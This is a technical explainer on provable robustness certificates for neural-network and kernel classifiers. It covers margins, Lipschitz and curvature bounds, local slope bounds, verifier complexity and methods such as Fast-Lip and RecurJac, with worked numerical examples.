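# Robustness certificates from cross-Lipschitz and curvature regularization

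## What a robustness certificate is

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier keeps its prediction at a particular input under every change to that input smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but that a neural network assigns to another class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits their discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated the evasion of support vector machines and neural networks as a minimization problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. As a first explanation, Szegedy's group bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input and found that the bounds were very large.

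A bound on how fast the class scores can change near an input yields a certificate, because a prediction with a clear lead then cannot flip until the perturbation reaches a certain size. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses such a bound to compute a separate guarantee for each input. Later certificates bound curvature, or how quickly that rate of change can vary.

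### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier maps an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, to one score per class: f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. The predicted class c has the highest score. For each rival class j, the score margin is

g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The class c is always the one predicted for the original input x, even when the margin is evaluated at a perturbed input x + δ. The prediction is therefore unchanged at x + δ as long as g_j(x + δ) is positive for every other class j.

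The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, the 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the max norm (index ∞) is the largest absolute change to any one feature. For δ = (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. The norm also affects which features change in the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the max norm leads to small changes spread over all features, while the 1-norm leads to sparse changes, in the extreme case to a single feature.

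The distance to the decision boundary, r*(x), is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that makes some margin g_j(x + δ) zero or negative. Computing r* is generally intractable for a neural network, so researchers bound it from below and above. A certificate r is a proved lower bound, r ≤ r*. An attack that finds a perturbation of size u that changes the prediction gives an upper bound, r* ≤ u.

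```
|---------------|-----------------|-----------------|---------> size of δ
0               r                 r*                u
           certificate      true distance   attack upper bound
```

Inputs often have limits, such as pixel values lying between 0 and 1. These limits rule out some perturbations, which can increase r* but never decrease it, so a certificate that ignores the limits is still valid.

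### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Let f_j(x) = ⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j, where w_j is a vector of weights, b_j is a constant and ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding δ to the input changes the margin over class j by ⟨w_c − w_j, δ⟩. Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual norm of the one with index p. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the max norm are dual to each other. It follows that

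g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − ‖w_c − w_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p,

and the right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖_p is below g_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q. At that size some δ turns Hölder's inequality into an equality and brings the margin to exactly zero, so the bound is attained. With several rivals, the nearest boundary counts:

r*(x) = min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

Take two features, three classes with weights w_1 = (4, 1), w_2 = (1, 5) and w_3 = (3, 1), no constants, and the input x = (3, 1). The scores are 13, 8 and 10, so the prediction is class 1, with margins of 5 over class 2 and 3 over class 3. The weight differences are w_1 − w_2 = (3, −4) and w_1 − w_3 = (1, 0). The second has length 1 in every norm, which puts the boundary with class 3 at distance 3. Class 2 has the lower score but the nearer boundary:

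| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Distance to class 2 | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| max norm | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 2-norm | 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 1-norm | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, 1.25) |

The example also gives values for the number line. Suppose we measure perturbations in the 2-norm and know the length of each weight vector, but not the lengths of their differences. The length of w_1 − w_j is at most the sum of the lengths of w_1 and w_j. Dividing the margins by these sums gives 0.54 for class 2 and 0.41 for class 3, so the certificate is the smaller value, 0.41. An attacker who alters only the second feature needs a change of 1.25. The true distance, 1, lies between the certificate and the size of this attack. Much of the certificate's shortfall comes from bounding two scores separately when only their difference matters, so Hein and Andriushchenko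 work with the difference from the start.

### Slope and curvature

A neural network has no single weight difference, so we use the gradient ∇g_j(y) at each point y instead. This is the vector of partial derivatives of the margin. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w_c − w_j everywhere and the Hessian is zero.

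A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g_j on a region if

|g_j(u) − g_j(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖_p for all u and v in the region.

The constant is global if the region is the whole input space and local if the region is smaller, such as a ball around x. Hein and Andriushchenko call the constant of g_j a cross-Lipschitz constant because g_j is a difference of two class scores. For a differentiable function on a convex region, the smallest valid L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient there; Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this for the 2-norm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Replacing ‖w_c − w_j‖_q with L in the linear formula gives a certificate, provided the ball of the resulting radius around x stays within the region where L is valid.

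That condition matters because local constants can be much smaller than global ones. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would determine the global constant, so a certificate based on it would badly underestimate the robustness of inputs far from them. Global bounds take little computation, however. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a valid bound, called the layer-product bound. Brau and colleagues describe it as typically very pessimistic for ordinarily trained networks.

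The curvature constant K applies the same definition to the gradient:

‖∇g_j(u) − ∇g_j(v)‖_2 ≤ K ‖u − v‖_2.

Where second derivatives exist, a curvature bound K keeps every eigenvalue of the Hessian between −K and K. The most common activation function, ReLU, is max(0, t). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so a ReLU network has no finite K in general. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), therefore lists curvature certificates as unavailable for ReLU networks. Smooth activations such as softplus, sigmoid and tanh avoid this problem because their second derivatives are bounded.

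### Penalty, proof and failed attack

Three things are easy to confuse in work on robustness: a training penalty on the gradient at the training points, a proved bound over a whole ball, and an attack that finds no adversarial example. A margin with a single input feature, g(t) = cos(100t), is enough to show how they differ. At the training point t = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is 0.

A gradient penalty at t = 0 is zero, its lowest possible value. Dividing the margin by the slope at that point would suggest an infinite radius, yet the margin reaches zero at t = π/200, about 0.016 away. A gradient-based attack that starts at t = 0 also misses this point because the zero gradient gives it no direction to move in, so its failure doesn't show that the prediction is robust. A proof has to consider the slope everywhere. The slope never exceeds 100 in absolute value, so the prediction holds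 up to a distance of 1/100 = 0.01, which is a correct certificate but smaller than the true distance.

Penalties can still help by shrinking the quantity that a later proof has to bound, but they do not replace the proof. Brau and colleagues give the example of Parseval networks, in which a penalty pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality and hence towards a Lipschitz constant of 1. To limit computation, training takes only a few correction steps per update, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal and the strict bound is lost. Adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed inputs found by an attack, also falls short of a proof. The attack only approximates the worst case, so training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues report that many defenses without guarantees looked effective against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned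 attacks weakened them.

Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier has exact certificates, but if its margins are tiny, they cover only very small perturbations and are of little use.

### Verifiers and the cost of an exact answer

A neural-network verifier takes an input and a radius ε and tries to prove that every margin stays positive throughout the ball of that radius. Li and colleagues express this as minimizing g_j(x + δ) over the ball and checking the sign of the minimum. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that complete verifiers usually use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until it has settled each one. Running a complete verifier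 repeatedly at different radii would narrow the range that contains r*.

An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set of simpler shape and computes a lower bound on the margin over that larger set. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the outputs that make it negative may be ones the network cannot produce. Lipschitz and curvature certificates are incomplete in the same sense. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out.

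Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and n ReLUs allow up to 2^n activation patterns. Linear programming can check one pattern quickly because the network is linear within it, but the number of patterns makes the problem hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued for NP-completeness in *Reluplex* (2017) by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. Inputs near 0 or 1 stand for false or true, and the output reaches a required range only if the formula has a solution. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in this argument. For example, the original proof of membership in NP relied on guessing a violating input without showing that it has a short description. Their version guesses the pattern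 of active ReLUs instead, then uses linear programming to check whether that pattern contains a violating input.

Deciding whether the ball contains an input that changes the prediction is NP-complete. Deciding whether the prediction holds throughout the ball is therefore co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2024) proves for the max norm in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*. The problem remains hard when the network's depth or width is restricted. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for such networks over any full-dimensional polyhedron of inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks only four neurons wide. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

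Wurm shows that it is also co-NP-complete to decide whether a given L is a valid anchored Lipschitz constant, meaning that it bounds the slope between the fixed input x and every other point of a max-norm ball. Practical certificates therefore use upper bounds that may be well above the smallest valid L.

Approximating the distance is hard too. For the 1-norm, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for a network with n neurons. Any fast certificate must therefore be very loose on some networks. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues found that their search could often ignore many of the 300 ReLUs in each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks they studied.

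### Certified accuracy

To compare classifiers, researchers fix a radius ε and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least ε. What they ultimately want to know is robust accuracy, the share that it labels correctly and that is in fact robust at ε. Certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy on a given test set because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, incomplete methods miss some robust inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the same point and adds that attacks can overestimate robust accuracy. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, has certificates for 60 of those, and an attack changes its label on 20 of the 90, its robust accuracy on that set is between 60% and 70%.

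The requirement that the predicted label be correct is essential because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 with a wide margin, the mistake can receive a large certificate, which guarantees that the classifier will read every input in the ball as a 1. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the moment of prediction. Certified accuracy can account for correctness only because the test set is labeled.

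## The guarantee from margin and local slope

Hein and Andriushchenko extend the distance formula for linear classifiers to any classifier whose scores have continuous gradients. They divide the margin by the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient near the input.

### Theorem and proof

Let B_p(x, R) be the ball of all points y with ‖y − x‖_p ≤ R, and let L_j(R) be the steepest slope of the margin over class j within that ball:

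L_j(R) = max over y in B_p(x, R) of ‖∇g_j(y)‖_q.

Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko guarantees that the prediction survives every perturbation smaller than

α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j(R) }.

To prove the guarantee, we choose a radius R, a rival class j and a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, and follow the line x + tδ from t = 0 to t = 1.

1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the margin is the integral of its rate of change along the line: g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.
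2. By Hölder's inequality, the margin can fall no faster at any t than ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. Hence g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt.
3. The whole line lies inside the ball, so the gradient norm in the integral never exceeds L_j(R). Hence g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j(R) ‖δ‖_p.

The last expression is positive when ‖δ‖_p is below g_j(x) / L_j(R). If this holds for every rival, class c keeps the highest score. The argument works for any R, so we can pick the R that gives the largest radius. Hein and Andriushchenko also include perturbations of size exactly α, but a linear classifier can tie at that size, so the strict inequality is safer.

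In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a shorter proof that starts directly from the Lipschitz inequality. They picture the margin inside a double cone with its tip at the input and sides of slope L and −L. The lower side reaches zero at distance g_j(x) / L from the input, so the margin cannot reach zero at any shorter distance.

Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and its slope by 10, which leaves α unchanged. A large margin therefore does not indicate robustness unless the slope is also known.

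The proof requires the slope bound only at points the perturbed input can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko note that if pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum can be taken over only the part of the ball within those limits. This can lower L_j(R) and enlarge the certificate.

### Why R appears twice

R is the radius of the ball in which we look for the steepest slope. It also caps the certificate, because the proof does not bound the slope outside that ball. A larger R raises the cap, but the ball may then include points where the slope is steeper.

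For example, the margin g(t) = 1 − t − t², with one input feature t, equals 1 at t = 0. Its steepest slope within distance R of that input is 1 + 2R.

| R | Steepest slope | Margin / slope | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ratio of margin to slope never increases as R grows, so the smaller of R and this ratio is largest when the two are equal, at R · L_j(R) = g_j(x). With several rivals, we solve this equation for each one and keep the smallest solution. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the best R by bisection.

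In the example, the best R is 0.5, and the margin reaches zero at t = 0.618. The slope grows without limit, so there is no finite global Lipschitz constant, and a certificate based on a global bound would be zero.

### An example with two units

A classifier with two features and two classes is small enough to work out by hand. Its scores are

f_1(x) = s(x_1) and f_2(x) = s(x_2), with s(z) = 0.1 log(1 + exp(10z)).

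The function s is the softplus that Hein and Andriushchenko use in their neural-network experiments. It is close to 0 for clearly negative z and close to z for clearly positive z. Its slope, 1 / (1 + exp(−10z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

At the input (0.3, −0.3) the scores are about 0.305 and 0.005, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.3. Because s always increases, the scores tie exactly where x_1 = x_2. The nearest such point is (0, 0), so the true Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.424.

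The gradient of the margin is (s′(x_1), −s′(x_2)). Both entries are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the gradient's length is below √2, and it approaches √2 as both features grow. The global cross-Lipschitz constant is therefore √2, which certifies a radius of 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212, half the true distance.

### Bounding the difference of two scores

Before this theorem, researchers had proposed controlling the Lipschitz constant of each score separately. Separate bounds do give a certificate, because of the triangle inequality:

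‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q ≤ ‖∇f_c(y)‖_q + ‖∇f_j(y)‖_q.

In the two-unit example each score has a global constant of 1. Their sum is 2, and the certificate shrinks from 0.212 to 0.15.

Two steep scores can have a nearly flat difference, so the inequality holds in only one direction. Adding 10x_1 to both scores in the example leaves every margin and prediction unchanged, but raises the constants of the two scores to 11 and about 10.05. The certificate from separate bounds drops to 0.014, while the one from the difference stays at 0.212. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, also stays the same when one function is added to all scores. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly penalize a large shared part.

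Many later certificates use a single constant L for the whole vector of scores F = (f_1, f_2, …):

‖F(u) − F(v)‖_p ≤ L ‖u − v‖_p.

The margin is entry c of F minus entry j. The weights 1 and −1 in this difference have dual norm 2^(1/q), so by Hölder's inequality the margin's own constant is at most 2^(1/q) · L. The certificate, in the form that Brau and colleagues give, is

(f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x)) / (2^(1/q) · L).

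The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for perturbations in the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the max norm. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) uses √2.

Once L is known, this form needs only one evaluation of the network to compute the margin and hence the certificate. In the two-unit example, L = 1 and √2 · L equals the pairwise constant, so both give the same certificate. Adding 10x_1 to both scores, however, raises L to about 14.9, and the certificate again falls to 0.014.

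The single constant also does not account for which rival class has the nearest boundary. For the linear classifier with weights (4, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 1), pairwise constants give the exact distance to the nearest boundary, which is 1 and belongs to class 2. With the single constant of about 6.2, the certificate uses the margin of 3 over the runner-up, class 3, and is only 0.34.

In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) measured the difference on networks trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet). They computed upper bounds on global Euclidean Lipschitz constants in three ways and averaged them over all pairs of classes.

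| Dataset | Difference of two scores | Sum of two separate constants | √2 times the constant of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.1 | 212.7 | 419.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.5 | 14.8 | 60.4 |

For the same margin, a constant of 64.1 gives a certified radius about 6.5 times as large as a constant of 419.8. On CIFAR-10 the factor is only about 2. These networks were trained with a method that uses the pairwise constants, and this may have widened the gap.

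Pairwise constants also require more computation. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that for many classes or very deep networks, the computation can become too intensive for training.

### Flat within classes, steep between them

A one-feature example shows how much a sharp transition between classes can cost a global certificate. Suppose the margin is 1 up to t = 0.9, falls in a straight line to −1 at t = 1.1, and stays there. The boundary is at t = 1 and the steepest slope is 10. For the input t = 0, the global constant certifies 1/10 = 0.1. A ball of radius just under 0.9 contains only flat ground, so the local certificate is 0.9. (Rounding the corners slightly, to make the gradient continuous, barely changes these values.)

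If the same drop happens between t = 0.99 and t = 1.01, the slope rises to 100. The global certificate shrinks to 0.01 and the local one grows to 0.99, although the true distance is still 1.

Inputs near the transition benefit less. With the original slope of 10, either constant gives a certificate of 0.1 at t = 0.8, where the true distance is 0.2. A ball of radius above 0.1 reaches the steep region, and the theorem then applies the slope of 10 to the whole ball.

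Hein and Andriushchenko compared global and local certificates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units. They trained the networks with no regularization, dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay (which penalizes large weights), or their own penalty on the gradients of score differences. The table gives the average ratio of the global certificate to the local one on test images.

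| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Penalty on score differences | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Local certificates were larger than global ones in every setting, by a factor of up to about eight. On MNIST without regularization, though, the global certificate was about two thirds as large as the local one. Both calculations used the difference between the two classes' output weights, so the gap does not come from bounding the scores separately.

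Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global Lipschitz constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. Fazlyab and colleagues later found support for this in ordinarily trained networks, where global constants certified none of the test images at the radii they tried. But when they trained networks to enlarge the certificates, global constants certified most MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images.

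### Where the bound loses tightness

Two steps of the proof can make the certificate smaller than the true distance. Step 2 uses Hölder's inequality, which gives a bound as if the perturbation pointed in the worst direction everywhere on the path. Step 3 then bounds the slope along the whole path by the steepest slope in the ball, even if that slope occurs far from the path.

The two-unit example shows how much each assumption weakens the guarantee. The shortest path to the boundary runs diagonally from (0.3, −0.3) to (0, 0). At the start the gradient is about (0.95, −0.05), so the margin falls fastest in a direction almost entirely along the first feature. The gradient turns along the path and lines up with it only at the boundary. The margin falls along the path at a constant rate of 0.707 per unit of distance.

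| Slope of the margin | Value | 0.3 / slope |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate of fall along the path | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| Average gradient length on the path | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Largest gradient length on the path | 0.954 | 0.314 |
| Largest gradient length anywhere | 1.414 | 0.212 |

Only the last row is a certificate, because a proof must cover every path and each of the other rows covers only one. Most of the loss in this example comes from using the slope at distant points. A local bound can reduce that loss, but even a perfect local bound would still assume the worst direction.

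Part of the loss in step 3 is avoidable in principle. The certificate compares other points only with the input x, not with each other, so an anchored Lipschitz constant is enough. For g(t) = 1 − t − t², the anchored constant within distance R is 1 + R instead of 1 + 2R. Solving R(1 + R) = 1 gives R ≈ 0.618, which is the exact distance to the point where g = 0. However, Wurm's hardness result implies that such constants are hard to compute for networks in general.

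The certificate is exact when the margin falls at the assumed rate all the way to the nearest boundary. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as do the signed distance classifiers that Brau and colleagues describe. These have two classes and a margin whose gradient has length 1 near the boundary, so the margin equals the distance to the boundary.

Capping the slope at 1 does not by itself keep it close to 1. If each layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it can shrink the gradient but not enlarge it. The actual slope may then end up far below 1, in which case the certificate is too small. Li, Haque and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation and counter it with layers that preserve the gradient's length.

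### ReLU networks

The theorem requires continuous gradients, which a ReLU network does not have. Its margin is piecewise linear, and the gradient is undefined where the pieces meet. Hein and Andriushchenko used softplus to avoid the problem, but a softplus network is a different classifier from the ReLU network it resembles, so its certificates do not apply to the ReLU network.

Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee to ReLU networks. They replace the gradient norm with the largest one-sided directional derivative. A one-sided directional derivative is the slope when leaving a point in a given direction, and it exists even at a kink. Their proof follows the margin along the line from one point to another. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs covers at most one interval of that line, and there are finitely many patterns, so the line has finitely many kinks. Between neighboring kinks,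 the margin is differentiable along the line and its slope is at most L. Adding up the intervals gives the same Lipschitz inequality as before, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

A more general argument uses Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero. At a kink, Clarke's generalized gradient replaces the gradient. It is the set of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so its generalized gradient at 0 is the interval [0, 1].

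Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm among these generalized gradients. The norm of an average of gradients cannot exceed the largest norm among them, so no generalized gradient at a kink has a larger norm than all the gradients around it. For a ReLU network, the maximum gradient norm over differentiable points therefore gives the local Lipschitz constant, as *LipBaB* (2021) notes.

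Software can still return a wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so its automatic differentiation gives a slope of 2 at t = 0. The same rule gives a slope of 0 at t = 0 for ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), which is also the identity. Jordan and Dimakis show that such errors occur only in networks whose kinks coincide in special ways, and that these networks occupy a set of volume zero in parameter space. For all other ReLU networks, the chain rule always returns a valid generalized gradient.

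## Computing a provable bound on the local slope

The certificate requires a proved upper bound on L_j(R), the steepest slope of the margin in the ball around the input. This bound has to come from the network's weights, because evaluating the gradient at sample points can miss a steeper point between them.

### One hidden layer

Hein and Andriushchenko derive such a bound for networks with one hidden layer and perturbations in the 2-norm. Hidden unit r computes σ(⟨u_r, x⟩), where u_r holds its input weights. The activation function σ must have a slope σ′ that is never negative and never decreases, as softplus does. Each class score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Let v_r be the weight of unit r in the predicted class's score minus its weight in the rival's score. The gradient of the margin is

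∇g_j(y) = Σ_r v_r σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) u_r,

and its squared length is a sum over all pairs of hidden units:

‖∇g_j(y)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩), with β_rm = v_r v_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩.

The coefficients β_rm are constants, so only the slopes vary over the ball. For any y within distance R of x, the value ⟨u_r, y⟩ differs from ⟨u_r, x⟩ by at most R‖u_r‖₂. The slope of unit r therefore lies between

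low_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖₂) and high_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖₂).

Proposition 2.2 of Hein and Andriushchenko bounds each pair separately. The largest contribution is β_rm · high_r · high_m if β_rm is positive and β_rm · low_r · low_m if it is negative. The square root of the sum of these bounds is an upper bound on L_j(R). A network with 1,024 hidden units has about 525,000 such pairs, and the sum must be recomputed for every rival class and every R.

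The formula shows that this slope bound grows with R, although Hein and Andriushchenko write that it decreases. A larger R raises every high slope and lowers every low slope. The positive terms increase and the negative terms move towards zero, so the sum can only rise. The margin divided by the bound does decrease.

The binary search for R still works because R times the slope bound increases with R. We can test a value of R, then try a larger one if the product is below the margin or a smaller one if it is above. Every R that passes the test is a valid certificate, so stopping the search early gives a smaller but still valid radius.

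In the two-unit example, the input is (0.3, −0.3) and the margin is 0.3. Each unit depends on a different feature, so ⟨u_1, u_2⟩ = 0 and only the terms that pair a unit with itself remain. The slope bound is the square root of s′(0.3 + R)² + s′(−0.3 + R)².

| R | Slope bound | 0.3 / slope bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.303 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.029 | 0.292 | 0.2 |
| 0.275 | 1.089 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
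| 0.4 | 1.238 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| no limit | 1.414 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The best certificate is about 0.275, compared with 0.212 from the global constant and a true distance of 0.424. The bound assumes that both units reach their highest slopes at once, although this doesn't happen at any single point in the ball. The exact local constant would certify about 0.281, so the assumption lowers the certificate by only about 0.006 here.

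The bound can be much looser when hidden units cancel. Suppose two hidden units read the same single feature with weight 1, and v_1 = 1 while v_2 = −1. Their contributions always cancel, so if we add a constant of 1, the margin is 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change the prediction. Here β_11 and β_22 are 1, while β_12 and β_21 are −1. The bound uses high slopes for the positive terms and low slopes for the negative ones, as if the two identical units could have different slopes. For large R, the bound approaches √2, and the certificate at the input 0 is only about 0.71.

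The ratios of global to local certificates given earlier depend on this bound. They compare two upper bounds, so they don't measure how far the true local slope is below the true global one.

### Gaussian kernels

Hein and Andriushchenko also bound the slope for kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to each training point. With the Gaussian kernel, the similarity between y and training point x_r is exp(−γ‖y − x_r‖₂²), where γ sets how quickly it fades with distance. The squared gradient of the margin is again a sum over pairs, this time of training points. Apart from constants, the term for points r and s is the product of two factors:

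⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ and exp(−γ(‖y − x_r‖₂² + ‖y − x_s‖₂²)).

Proposition 2.1 uses exact formulas for the largest and smallest values of each factor over the ball and combines them according to the sign of the pair's coefficient. Hein and Andriushchenko call the resulting bound "not very tight" and attribute this to bounding each term separately.

The bound on even a single term can be loose, because the term's factors peak on opposite sides of the ball. The inner product is largest at the point in the ball farthest from the midpoint of x_r and x_s, while the exponential is largest at the point closest to it. For example, with one feature, one training point at 1 with coefficient 1, γ = 1, and a ball of radius 0.5 around 0, the steepest slope in the ball is 0.86, but the bound is 2.34.

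The number of pairs is another obstacle. The 60,000 training images of MNIST form about 1.8 billion pairs, so Hein and Andriushchenko could compute the guarantees only for their best parameter settings. They obtained smaller certificates for kernel methods than for neural networks and attributed the difference mainly to the loose bound.

### Why depth makes the pair expansion too expensive

With more hidden layers, the gradient becomes a sum over paths through the network. Each path passes through one unit per layer and contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their technique would have to treat almost every path separately. Two hidden layers of 1,024 units each give about a million paths, so the squared gradient has about a trillion ordered pairs of paths. A third layer of the same size multiplies the number of pairs by about a million.

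Methods for deep networks avoid listing paths. They use the chain rule, which writes the gradient as a product of matrices. For a network with two hidden layers,

∇g_j(y)ᵀ = vᵀ D₂(y) W₂ D₁(y) W₁.

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and v is the difference between the two classes' output weights. The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the activation functions. Only D₁ and D₂ depend on y, so a local bound requires bounding their entries over the ball.

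### Intervals for every entry of the gradient

Fast-Lip, an algorithm from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, takes a network's weights, an input, a norm and a radius. It computes an interval for each entry of the gradient and derives a local Lipschitz constant from these intervals.

The method first bounds the input to every ReLU over the ball, using the same kind of linear relaxations as incomplete verifiers. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input stays positive, its slope is 1 throughout the ball, and if they show that the input stays negative, its slope is 0. Otherwise, the slope could be either.

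In a network with one hidden layer, each gradient entry is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is the product of an output weight, a slope and an input weight. Suppose that, for one entry, a ReLU that is always active contributes 2, and two uncertain ReLUs contribute 3 and −4 when active. The entry then lies between 2 − 4 = −2 and 2 + 3 = 5. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip computes such intervals one layer at a time, starting from the output.

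Finally, it takes the largest absolute value of each entry and computes the dual norm of the resulting vector. The result is a valid upper bound, but it may be loose because the worst activation patterns for different entries can be incompatible.

Fast-Lip computes its bound with matrix products. On MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, it took about 0.2 seconds per image for a two-layer network and 1.1 seconds for a three-layer one, on a single processor core. Its average certified radii in the max norm were 0.025 for two layers and 0.012 for three. The layer-product bound gave 0.0026 and 0.00007, so Fast-Lip's radius was about 10 times larger for two layers and more than 100 times larger for three. Fast-Lip's radius still roughly halved with the extra layer, although the attacks needed slightly larger perturbations on the deeper network.

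Much of that loss comes from ignoring how the bounded quantities depend on each other. For example, if Y_1 and Y_2 both equal 1 + d for the same uncertain slope d between 0 and 1, the gradient Y_1 − Y_2 is zero. If we keep only the intervals for Y_1 and Y_2, which both run from 1 to 2, we can conclude only that the gradient is between −1 and 1.

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) recovers some of this information from signs. When an interval shows that Y_r is positive throughout the ball, the worst slope for the activation it multiplies depends only on the sign of the next weight. RecurJac fixes that slope at its highest or lowest value, merges the weight matrices on either side into one, and repeats the step on the resulting shallower network. In the example above, the merged weights cancel and the bound is exactly zero. Entries whose sign is uncertain still get plain intervals.

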